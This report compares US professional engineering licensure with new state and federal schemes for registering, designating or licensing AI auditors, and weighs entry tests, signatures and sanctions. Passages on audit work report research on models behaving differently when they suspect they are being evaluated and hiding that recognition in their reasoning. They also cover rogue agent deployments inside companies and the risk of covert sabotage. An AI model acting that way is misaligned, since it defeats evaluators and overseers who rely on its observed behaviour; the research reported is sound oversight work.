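# Professional Engineering Licensure as a Model for Licensing AI Auditors

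## How engineers are licensed and what AI auditors do

In the United States, a professional engineer (PE) is licensed by a state to offer engineering services to the public. To get a licence, an engineer normally earns a degree, passes two national examinations and works under supervision for about four years. The licence lets the engineer use a seal (a stamp and signature) to accept professional responsibility for a drawing, calculation or report.

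AI auditors have no such path into their work. An AI auditor is a person or organisation that assesses an AI system, or its developer's safety practices, for someone else's use. Those who mainly test what a model can do and how it behaves are usually called evaluators. Demand for these people has grown quickly. Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators and another that creates a registry of them. On 6 December, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

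Somebody will have to judge who is fit to audit AI. Engineering faced the same problem more than a century ago and settled on an elaborate licensing system, with work reserved for license holders, examinations, years of supervised practice, and a seal. Would these also work for AI auditors?

Advocates of AI audits more often compare auditors to accountants than to engineers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens independent AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Accounting is the closer match in one respect, since an accountant inspects other people's work, while a PE mostly seals work they did or supervised themselves. But engineering is closer in subject matter, because an engineer has to judge whether a complicated technical thing will fail and hurt people, which is roughly what the public wants to know about a powerful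 AI model.

### The path to a PE licence

The states license engineers, not the federal government. Every state, the District of Columbia and four territories have at least one board that decides who may practise. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), a nonprofit founded in 1920. NCEES writes the national examinations and a model law that each legislature can adopt, alter or ignore, but it does not issue licences. Its *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) allows any member board to bring a matter of policy before the Council, so the national rules come from the state boards.

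Governors appoint most board members, according to NCEES's statistics yearbook, *Squared* (2026). The 69 member boards, some of which deal only with surveyors, have 623 seats in total. Licensed engineers and surveyors hold about seven in ten of the filled seats, and members of the public hold 97.

A future PE usually begins with a degree from an engineering programme accredited by ABET. NCEES is a member society of ABET and appoints a delegate to ABET's board, which gives the licensing side a say in what engineering schools must teach. Candidates with other degrees, most of whom studied abroad, generally need a separate evaluation of their education. NCEES completed 4,188 of these evaluations between October 2024 and September 2025.

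Candidates take the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) examination near graduation. In 2024–25, 57,902 people took it, the most in any year since NCEES moved to computer-based testing. Between 61 and 69 per cent of first-time candidates passed, depending on the discipline. Those who pass cannot yet practise independently and begin a waiting period of about four years of engineering work, in which they are supposed to learn what a university cannot teach.

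After that the candidate takes the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) examination in a single discipline, such as geotechnical engineering, fire protection or electrical power. About 29,800 people took it in 2024–25. First-time pass rates in the large disciplines ranged from 58 per cent in electrical power to 77 per cent in thermal and fluid systems, and people who had failed before did much worse. Candidates with four years of experience are the most likely to pass. Those with less or more experience pass less often, which may reflect who delays the examination as much as what people learn or forget. The discipline nearest to AI is computer engineering, where only 21 people took the examination for the first time and five retook it.

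After passing both examinations, a candidate for a PE licence applies to a state board with university transcripts, confirmation of past employment and professional references, and the board decides whether to grant it. A licensed engineer may seal documents only for work over which he or she had responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision. Engineers must renew their licences every one to three years, depending on the state, and most boards require evidence of continuing education, measured in professional development hours.

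A licence is valid only in the state that issued it. An engineer in Ohio who wins a contract in Texas needs a Texas licence too, but doesn't have to repeat the examinations. Boards grant the additional licence by comity, which means they accept the qualifications the engineer has already shown to another board. To reduce paperwork, NCEES keeps a file called the Record, which holds the engineer's transcripts, examination results, licences, work history and references, and sends it to any board on request. It did so 63,080 times in 2024–25. Nearly four per cent of the engineers and surveyors with a Record have used it more than twenty times, so a nationwide practice is possible, though it requires renewing many licences.

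### Why it began, and how many engineers hold a licence

Wyoming passed the first engineering licensure law in 1907. The law is usually traced to disputes over water. Settlers who wanted to irrigate land had to file maps and plans with the state, and the state engineer, Clarence Johnston, found that lawyers, notaries and others with no training were drawing them up. Bad surveys led to conflicting claims to scarce water, so the state stopped accepting these documents from people who had not shown that they could do the work. Other states passed similar laws over the next decade. NCEES now describes the purpose of these laws more broadly, as safeguarding public health, safety and welfare.

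In Wyoming, the state itself read the documents, could see that many were poor, and knew what a good one looked like. With AI audits, only the first of these conditions is beginning to hold.

NCEES counted 46,812 licences in 1937 and 1,021,124 in 2025, the first total above a million. These totals count an engineer licensed in five states five times. In Wyoming, for example, 1,173 licensees live in the state and 7,657 do not. The number of engineers who hold a licence in the state where they live is a better guide to the number of people. NCEES puts it at 537,991, but this is too high because twelve jurisdictions, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, do not separate residents from non-residents, and the national total treats all 174,254 of their licences as residents'. Excluding those licences leaves 363,737, so the number of individual PEs is probably between 364,000 and 538,000.

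NCEES does not say what share of all American engineers these licensees make up, because its boards report on the people they license and have no reason to count the rest. The share would also depend on who counts as an engineer. Software companies, for example, give the title out freely, and counting everyone who holds it would lower the share. Many engineers legally work without a licence because many states have an industrial exemption for employees of manufacturers, utilities and similar firms. Because this exemption leaves such a large gap, the model needs to be applied carefully to AI auditors who work for, or inside, technology companies.

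### Licensure, certification, registration and accreditation

Four words turn up constantly in proposals about AI auditors, and people often use one where they mean another.

Licensure is a legal rule that only people who have met set requirements may do certain work. The Professional Engineer (PE) licence is the standard example. Someone who offers to design a public bridge without one breaks the law, even if the design is good.

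Certification is an organization's statement that a person has met its standard, but people without it can still do the work. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, awards the title of Certified Information Systems Auditor to those who pass its exam and can show relevant experience. An employer may require the title, but auditors can legally work without it.

Registration is entry on an official list. It can be compulsory and still reveal nothing about ability, as with a register that asks only for a name, an address and a fee. California's new registry of AI auditors belongs under this heading. It also shows how far the unit has shifted from the individual. An earlier text of the bill, the California Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, defined an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system for a third party,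 and a committee analysis from the California State Assembly has a version with academic institutions and nonprofits added. A PE licence can only belong to a human being. (Engineers have confused matters here, since some states long called their licensees "registered" engineers although the registration required examinations.)

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance services, according to the biographical note to an article by its chief executive (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The article discusses who audits the AI auditors, a question in which the firm has an obvious commercial interest. For AI evaluators more generally, accreditation is still a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)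 proposes a new body that would provide accreditation and funding. ABET's accreditation of degree programmes is similar, with a university department in place of the testing firm.

A state might combine these arrangements by licensing individuals, allowing only accredited firms to employ them, and keeping a public register of both. But the arrangements protect the public in different ways. Certification and accreditation help clients who care about quality find it. Licensure also deals with clients who do not care, or who would prefer a lenient auditor, because it prevents them from hiring an unqualified one. Those clients are the main concern when developers choose their own auditors.

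### Three kinds of AI audit work

The terms for the work are also used inconsistently. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) found that people use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably in some places and as distinct terms in others. Red-teaming, for example, means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Bogen argues that the testers should be a broad group, free to choose their methods, if the aim is to discover unforeseen harms, but that a few specialists with a fixed protocol may do better if the aim is to check whether one safeguard holds. A licence for red-teaming would have to specify which of these jobs it covered. Sorting the work by what the auditor examines is more useful here than sorting it by label.

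Some auditors check whether a developer has complied with a law or with its own safety framework, the document in which a company sets out how it will measure and limit dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's latest releases with California's AI safety law and with OpenAI's own commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This is an accusation, not a finding by a court or regulator. The method is simple. The auditor lists what the company promised and what it published, then looks for gaps. This takes the skills of a careful lawyer or compliance officer. An outsider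 can do it without seeing the model, but it can show only that a document is missing, not whether an existing document is true.

Other auditors test the model. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported one such test in August 2026. The researchers gave frontier models (the most capable of their time) the same underlying tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but when a model had reason to think that the user worked for an AI company, its answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a troubling detail from Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Older models' written reasoning sometimes revealed that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

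The result matters for every other test. Engineering examiners can assume that a steel beam carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI evaluator cannot assume that a model behaves the same way when it is being observed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about thirty AI companies, told Krywko that one has to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt was unconvinced, because such sampling does not help anyone anticipate new problems. When two experienced practitioners disagree about something so basic, it is hard to see what the correct answer in an examination would be.

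Such tests can also grow into studies of how developers use their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had. METR considered several dangers, including rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. It expected these to become substantially harder to eliminate in the coming months. METR also said the process had no established template and thanked the companies' staff for developing one along the way.

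The remaining kind of work is reviewing a developer's risk report, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's less capable models, automating research and development. METR restated the argument in its own words and then assessed it, using material that Anthropic had not made public. It found that the report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from finding that the risk was high. An engineer who checks a colleague's calculations may likewise send them back without believing that the building will collapse.

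Two months before, METR (2026) had done the same for Anthropic's report on sabotage, the possibility that the model would covertly work against the people relying on it. For that review, METR saw the unredacted text, so it could also comment on what Anthropic had left out of the public version. Reviews of this quality are valuable, but they still depend on the developer's willingness to have them. When Anthropic issued another risk report in August 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review but had not used it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought the Trust should request one next time.

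AI audits require different skills that only partly overlap. Someone who can spot a missing risk assessment may be unable to design an experiment on a language model, and a skilled experimenter may misread a statute. PE exams are divided by discipline because an engineer who is competent with bridges may not be competent with boilers. A single licence for "AI auditing" would give little information about which kinds of audit its holder can do.

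### Who does the work, and how few they are

Much of the best-known work on frontier models comes from nonprofit research groups such as METR and Transluce. Commercial firms also do this work. Besides Schellman, they include Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, and a number of start-ups, as Curi described in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Watchdogs such as the Midas Project work from the outside without a contract. Governments are involved through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators.

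The Federation of American Scientists says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That is nearly true of work that requires inside access, but it is too strong as a general claim, given what the Midas Project did with public documents.

AI auditing is a small field, though its exact size is hard to determine. By Johnson's count, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a September 2026 letter on standards for independent evaluators, and not all of them do audits. For comparison, volunteers filled almost 1,400 places in a single year at meetings to help write and review NCEES's exams. Krywko reports a shortage of qualified people. Chiodo's standard would make it worse because he wants an audit team to include every role on the development team, arguing that a team cannot audit a role it lacks.

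The field's small size also means that auditors can have personal ties to the companies they examine. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Another person had recently left Anthropic to work at METR. These ties don't prove bias, and people who have built frontier models are plausibly the best at examining them. But a licensing board for AI auditors set up today would have to recruit its members, examiners and first candidates from the same few hundred people, who know each other.

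Evaluators have begun to set terms for themselves. The letter that Johnson mentions, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), covers outside organisations that work inside AI companies. Its signatories want these organisations to be free of ownership or control by frontier developers, to have no other significant business with them, and to take no payment that depends on the findings. They also want several organisations to work at the same time, each with deep technical expertise in its area of risk. The financial conditions are specific enough to check, but the expertise condition is not, because the letter includes no way for a company or the public to recognise that expertise. A licence is one way to show that an evaluator has it.

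### What the engineers' society wants

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has already called for licensing in AI, but it focused on people other than auditors. It says that "individuals who design, develop, deploy, or oversee AI systems" with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as professional engineering licensure. It argues that licensing ensures these people have the necessary qualifications, experience, commitment and accountability. It also says that other technical professionals on the team should meet the same professional and ethical standards, so that everyone involved puts public safety first.

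NSPE offers no evidence that licensing would have this effect, and a society of licensed engineers has its own reasons to want licensing extended. NSPE also doesn't define what counts as a direct impact on public safety, the most important phrase in its position. A controller for a water treatment plant clearly has one, and NSPE lists energy, water, healthcare and transport among the critical domains. It is harder to decide whether a general-purpose model does, because someone may later connect it to a water plant even if its developers had no such use in mind. The people who trained the model would need no licence under a narrow reading of the phrase, but a broad reading would require one for almost everyone at a frontier developer.

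Outside auditors fit NSPE's position poorly on either reading. Someone at METR who reviews a risk report has not designed or deployed anything, and does not oversee the model in the ordinary sense of having authority over it, since the developer can release the model regardless of the review. A later passage of the statement lists people who "consult" on AI systems, which might include a paid evaluator. NSPE also asks for rigorous verification, testing and continuous monitoring, but does not require that anyone independent carry them out. Its case rests on the harm that an incompetent builder can do directly. The case for licensing auditors has to start from the indirect harm that incompetent auditors do when they give other people a reason to trust a system they should have doubted.

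## What the law now requires of AI auditors

Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and none requires a test of whether an individual can do the job. California will require auditors to register but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but won't keep a list of suitable ones. Virginia ordered a study. Members of Congress have drafted bills that go further, including one that would create a federal licence, but for organisations rather than individuals.

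### California's registry

AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, as chapter 178 of that year's statutes. Its main provisions take effect on 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). By that date, the Government Operations Agency must create a public registry on its website, set an annual fee that covers no more than its costs, and give people a way to report misconduct.

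The enacted text of AB 1405 keeps the bill's earlier definition of an AI auditor, which covers both individuals and companies. A freelance auditor can register, and a firm with thousands of staff can register once for everyone it assigns to an audit. The definition in SB 813, a companion law, also includes academic institutions and nonprofits. An incorporated nonprofit presumably counts as a corporation under AB 1405, but the difference between the definitions makes it less clear whether a university laboratory qualifies.

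The act governs "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of the framework and the developer's compliance is a clear example. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may fall outside the definition, because the tester is examining the model and not the developer's controls. If so, many AI evaluators will not need to register.

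The act's final definition covers audits that a developer buys voluntarily as well as those required by another state statute. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), covered only the required audits, and the committee noted that no state statute yet required any.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. This ban makes the registry look like a licence. To register, an auditor files its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of itself of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must refer to any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The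 agency then publishes the file with a registration number and a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

The word "any" means that an auditor with no certifications lists none, and one that makes no claims for its methods has nothing to justify. The statute gives no grounds for refusing a complete filing, though the agency could add some by regulation. The 2025 version required a procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the auditor followed good practice. That requirement would have given clients and rival auditors something to criticise, but it is not in the final text.

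Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must give the client a report on the audit's scope and results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any gaps in the evidence or access they had. The report includes a signed and dated statement from the AI auditor that the audit met the act's requirements. Since an AI auditor can be a corporation, a company officer who took no part in the audit could presumably sign. The 2025 version called for a statement from "each auditor", which came closer to naming the people responsible.

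The act covers competence mainly in one sentence, which requires a registered auditor to ensure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the audit, including any specialised expertise. A collective standard suits work that needs such different skills. But the auditor judges its own staff without anyone checking that judgement beforehand, and the rule sets no minimum for any individual member of the team, including whoever signs.

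AB 1405 leaves out the other requirements of engineering licensure. It requires no examination, degree, period of supervised experience or continuing education. An auditor who registers in 2029 can stay on the list by paying the annual fee, keeping the entry accurate and avoiding violations. The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, so it could add an examination later without a new statute, but it is not obliged to.

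When someone reports a violation, the agency may investigate. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removal, the auditor must get written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The act sets no fines of its own. Removal would hurt a firm that depends on covered audits, but it applies only to the registrant. If that is a company, the act does not stop the people who did the bad audit from joining or founding another registered company.

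Accountants must also register, but the act treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow California's accountancy law and the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Those standards include a duty of professional competence, but passing an accountancy examination is weak evidence that someone can judge a safety case for a language model. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Legislators could leave discipline to a professional board because accountants already had one. The act makes no comparable arrangement for professional engineers.

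### Designation in California

On the same day, Governor Newsom approved SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs). The act defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models.

The bill changed so much as it moved through the legislature that descriptions from only a few months earlier are misleading. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the successive versions. In 2025 the bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. A later version weakened that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. By July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write two levels of standards,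 one for minimum compliance with the law and another for safety well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, called IVOs "effectively super-auditors".

On 24 August the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, removed the commission and both sets of standards. The Assembly passed the bill six days later by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

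Under the enacted text, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risk, employs "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to the information in its application. Grounds for losing the designation include misrepresentation, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

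How much expertise is "sufficient" depends on criteria the agency has yet to write. It could, for example, require an IVO to employ people who hold a particular certificate. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineering boards also rely on practitioners to decide who is competent, but those practitioners are judging future colleagues. Under this law, the agency must consult employees of the companies that IVOs will assess about what an assessor should know.

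No developer has to use an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary, and the act states that it does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI. Only one clause remains of the protection from lawsuits. Under that clause, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant to a case about harm but does not settle it.

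A PE licence combines a test of competence with a ban on unlicensed practice. California has no equivalent for AI auditors. Under AB 1405, only registered people may do covered audits, but they don't have to pass a test to register. SB 813 provides for a judgement of competence, but people who haven't been judged competent can still assess AI risks. The Transparency Coalition therefore overstates the arrangement when it calls it a state licensing process for IVOs.

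### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026 and requires yearly independent audits. This created a demand for audits that California had not. California and New York already had laws on the transparency of large AI developers, but the audit requirement goes significantly further, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

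The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting these conditions if that is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

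The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This test is odd because it judges an organisation by the people it has hired but gives no way to judge their expertise. The developer chooses the auditor, and the act does not provide for a state agency to approve the auditor in advance. The act does ban financial interests between the two and payment that depends on the result.

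The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase is familiar from accountancy, which has such standards, but it is much less clear what an auditor of frontier AI safety would have to follow.

The report ends with the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results. This is the closest any rule enacted so far comes to an engineer's seal, because it appears to require a named person, and the report must also list everyone who took part. But the act does not define a lead auditor or set any qualification for one. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to developers. A lead auditor who signs a careless report risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit under another law, but has no auditing licence that could be revoked.

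A developer that hires a poor auditor might itself be in breach, since it has not had the audit the act describes. This risk gives it some reason to choose carefully. In its advice to clients, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. The firm suggests that developers start looking now and consider whether cybersecurity auditors could acquire the missing expertise by 2028.

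Illinois also requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so after a few years the public might be able to compare several auditors' work. California's act requires the auditor only to give its report to the client and keep its records for ten years.

Virginia came closest to creating a state licence. As introduced by Delegate Cliff Hayes, HB797 (VPAP, 2026) would have let any person or entity apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to act as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The legislature replaced the licensing scheme with a study, then passed the bill 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom (2026), which sponsored California's SB 813, still welcomed Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO idea through legislation.

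The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It must study a licensing scheme, and decide which agency could run one, only if it recommends a framework. The act set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report. The Transparency Coalition, writing a few days before the deadline, expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law worked as intended. That overstates the act, which leaves the commission free to recommend no framework.

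### Proposals in Congress and from Anthropic

The clearest proposal for a licence is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft that members of the House of Representatives released on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote the draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists it as an operational licence requirement.

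According to the California Assembly committee's summary, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs. It would set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, receive their audit results, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify their compliance and assess the adequacy of their safety frameworks. An unlicensed auditor would not meet this requirement, so the draft both sets qualifications for auditors and reserves the work for those who hold a licence. This resembles PE licensure, except that the licence would be held by an organisation rather than an individual engineer.

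The bills that attracted attention later in the year rely more on the government's own evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A government that employs evaluators can examine them when it hires them, as it does with other inspectors, so it doesn't need a licence for that purpose, but it still has to know what to test.

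Anthropic has changed its position on licensing more than once. According to the Assembly committee, in 2024 the company expected third-party tests to become a legal requirement eventually but thought the right design was not yet obvious. In June 2026 it published a framework that would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, much as METR has done by agreement. To increase the supply of evaluators, Anthropic suggested published standards, government or pooled funding, and "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators".

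Four months later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress.

The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because "exploring" a licence does not mean promising to require one. The difference may also have an innocent explanation. There are so few evaluators that introducing a licence at the same time as a duty to hire one might leave developers with nobody to hire. But developers also benefit from being free to choose their evaluator, and the June framework had called for a "qualified" one. Without a licence or some substitute, the developer will often decide what "qualified" means.

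### Why the credential goes to organisations

Legislators had practical reasons to impose duties on organisations rather than individuals. One person could hardly carry out many of these duties, such as protecting a developer's secrets from hackers, storing records for ten years and keeping staff with a conflict of interest away from a project. Developers also sign contracts with organisations, and evaluators such as METR and Transluce are already organisations.

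California's rule that a team must "collectively" have the skills is also a sensible response to the breadth of the work. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813's original seven-member commission because, it said, no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards in healthcare, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. If that is right, it is hard to expect one auditor to have that expertise.

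Before a state can examine people for an individual credential, someone also has to decide what they should know and write questions with defensible answers. An agency needs much less to designate an organisation, because it can judge the organisation's application and past reports. That is an advantage in a field where experienced auditors disagree about basic methods.

Teamwork alone does not explain why legislators chose to regulate firms rather than individual AI auditors. Engineers design airports and power stations in large teams, yet the states require an identifiable engineer to take responsible charge of the work he or she seals. Accountancy is an even closer precedent. AB 1405 itself refers to both the licences that California's accountancy board gives to individuals and the permits it gives to firms. Legislators could have used both levels for AI auditors, but they used only the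 firm level, which did not require an examination.

This choice allows an organization to keep its credential after losing the competence behind it. Suppose a small firm registers in California on the strength of one excellent researcher, who then leaves for a developer. The firm must update its entry within 90 days if the published information is no longer accurate, but the act does not require it to name its staff. It would breach the rule on collective skills at its next audit, but the breach might go unnoticed. An IVO must report changes to its application, but only once a year. In Illinois, the developer at least receives a list of the people who worked on each audit.

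### Standards first or a registry first

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for AI auditors who were "standards-based and standards-bound professionals", with certificates to confirm their expertise and consequences for misconduct or negligence. They described the existing supply of AI audits as "virtually non-existent" and thought professional standards should exist before the state registered auditors.

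The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a similar case. In 2025 it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. In August 2026, after McNerney had removed the commission, it sent him a letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). It welcomed the change but objected that an IVO would not have to show a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised system, or independent validation of its methods. Customers and courts might therefore take the state's designation as proof of quality that nobody had established.

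These criticisms are largely right about the text, but the groups that made them had reasons to prefer delay. The Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems auditors might examine, and the accounting firm EY. It instead recommended risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. It also warned that the clause on lawsuits could push companies into buying audits defensively. An opponent who wants higher standards for auditors but would rather not have mandatory audits may have little incentive to see the standards finished.

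Supporters saw the registry as a way to get the standards written. AB 1405's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, presented it as setting minimum standards of transparency, competence and ethics. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the Senate committee that a new field "needs structure and standards to grow" and that the bill would help create a new professional sector. Oakland Privacy hoped, more modestly, that companies new to audits could look up auditors' qualifications in one place. It thought that creating a market would itself draw people into the work.

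The Assembly committee took the business letter as evidence that legislation was needed. It reasoned that if earlier audit bills had failed because nobody had settled who could conduct an audit and by what standards, then legislators should create that framework. Two other bills at the time would have had the attorney general set professional standards for auditors of companion chatbots. Legislators were willing to let a public body write such standards if no profession was ready to do so.

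Engineering's history gives supporters some encouragement, because Wyoming passed its law thirteen years before NCEES was founded, without waiting for a national profession with a national examination. But Wyoming required proof of ability, and California's registry begins without that requirement. The registry will collect operating procedures and complaints, which may help the agency see what goes wrong. The agency will not routinely receive audit reports, so it may learn less about good audits than it could.

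Britain has tried to build the profession before legally requiring credentials. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed work on a code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for certifying or registering practitioners. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered the same path in *Going pro* (2025). This order lets practitioners agree on what competence means before the law makes anyone's livelihood depend on it. Voluntary certificates can then show which requirements are useful, and a mistake in one does not keep competent people from working.

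The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a U.S. federal agency, gave similar advice in 2024. It recommended that government work with interested groups on audit methods and auditor certification. It added that, until there were agreed standards, auditors should show their work so that others could evaluate them.

The weakness of waiting is that a voluntary profession cannot bind auditors who decline to join it or developers who prefer to hire them. It also has no deadline for agreeing on a code or a syllabus, while Illinois's audits begin in January 2028 regardless. Of the two approaches, California's is more likely to produce requirements that bind everyone, provided that the agency uses its power to set standards of competence. If it does not, the state will ban unlisted auditors from working but offer no assurance that the listed ones are competent, and that assurance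 is what justifies such bans in engineering.

### How the schemes compare with the PE licence

| Scheme | Who holds the credential | Entry test | Signature | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE licence | An individual | Usually an accredited degree, two examinations and about four years' experience | The engineer seals work done under his or her responsible charge | The state board can suspend or revoke the licence |
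| California AB 1405 | A registered person, partnership or corporation | None; the auditor files information and pays a fee | The AI auditor, which may be a company, signs and dates a statement | Removal from the registry and referral to enforcement authorities; the accountancy board investigates accountants |
| California SB 813 | An AI auditor that the state designates as an IVO | Criteria that the agency must write by 1 January 2028 | No signature rule | Suspension or loss of the designation |
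| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | No state test; the developer must retain a third party with "demonstrated competence" | The lead auditor signs to certify the results | Fines for developers, none for auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; the act orders a study | None | None | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A federally licensed IVO | Qualifications that a federal centre would set | None in the California committee's summary | Suspension or revocation of the licence, or other discipline |

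## Scope of practice and exemptions

A legislature that reserves work for licence holders has to define that work. California's AB 1405 defines it narrowly, as a "covered audit" concerning the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Engineering statutes use far broader definitions and rely on other rules and exemptions to keep the restriction workable.

### How states define engineering

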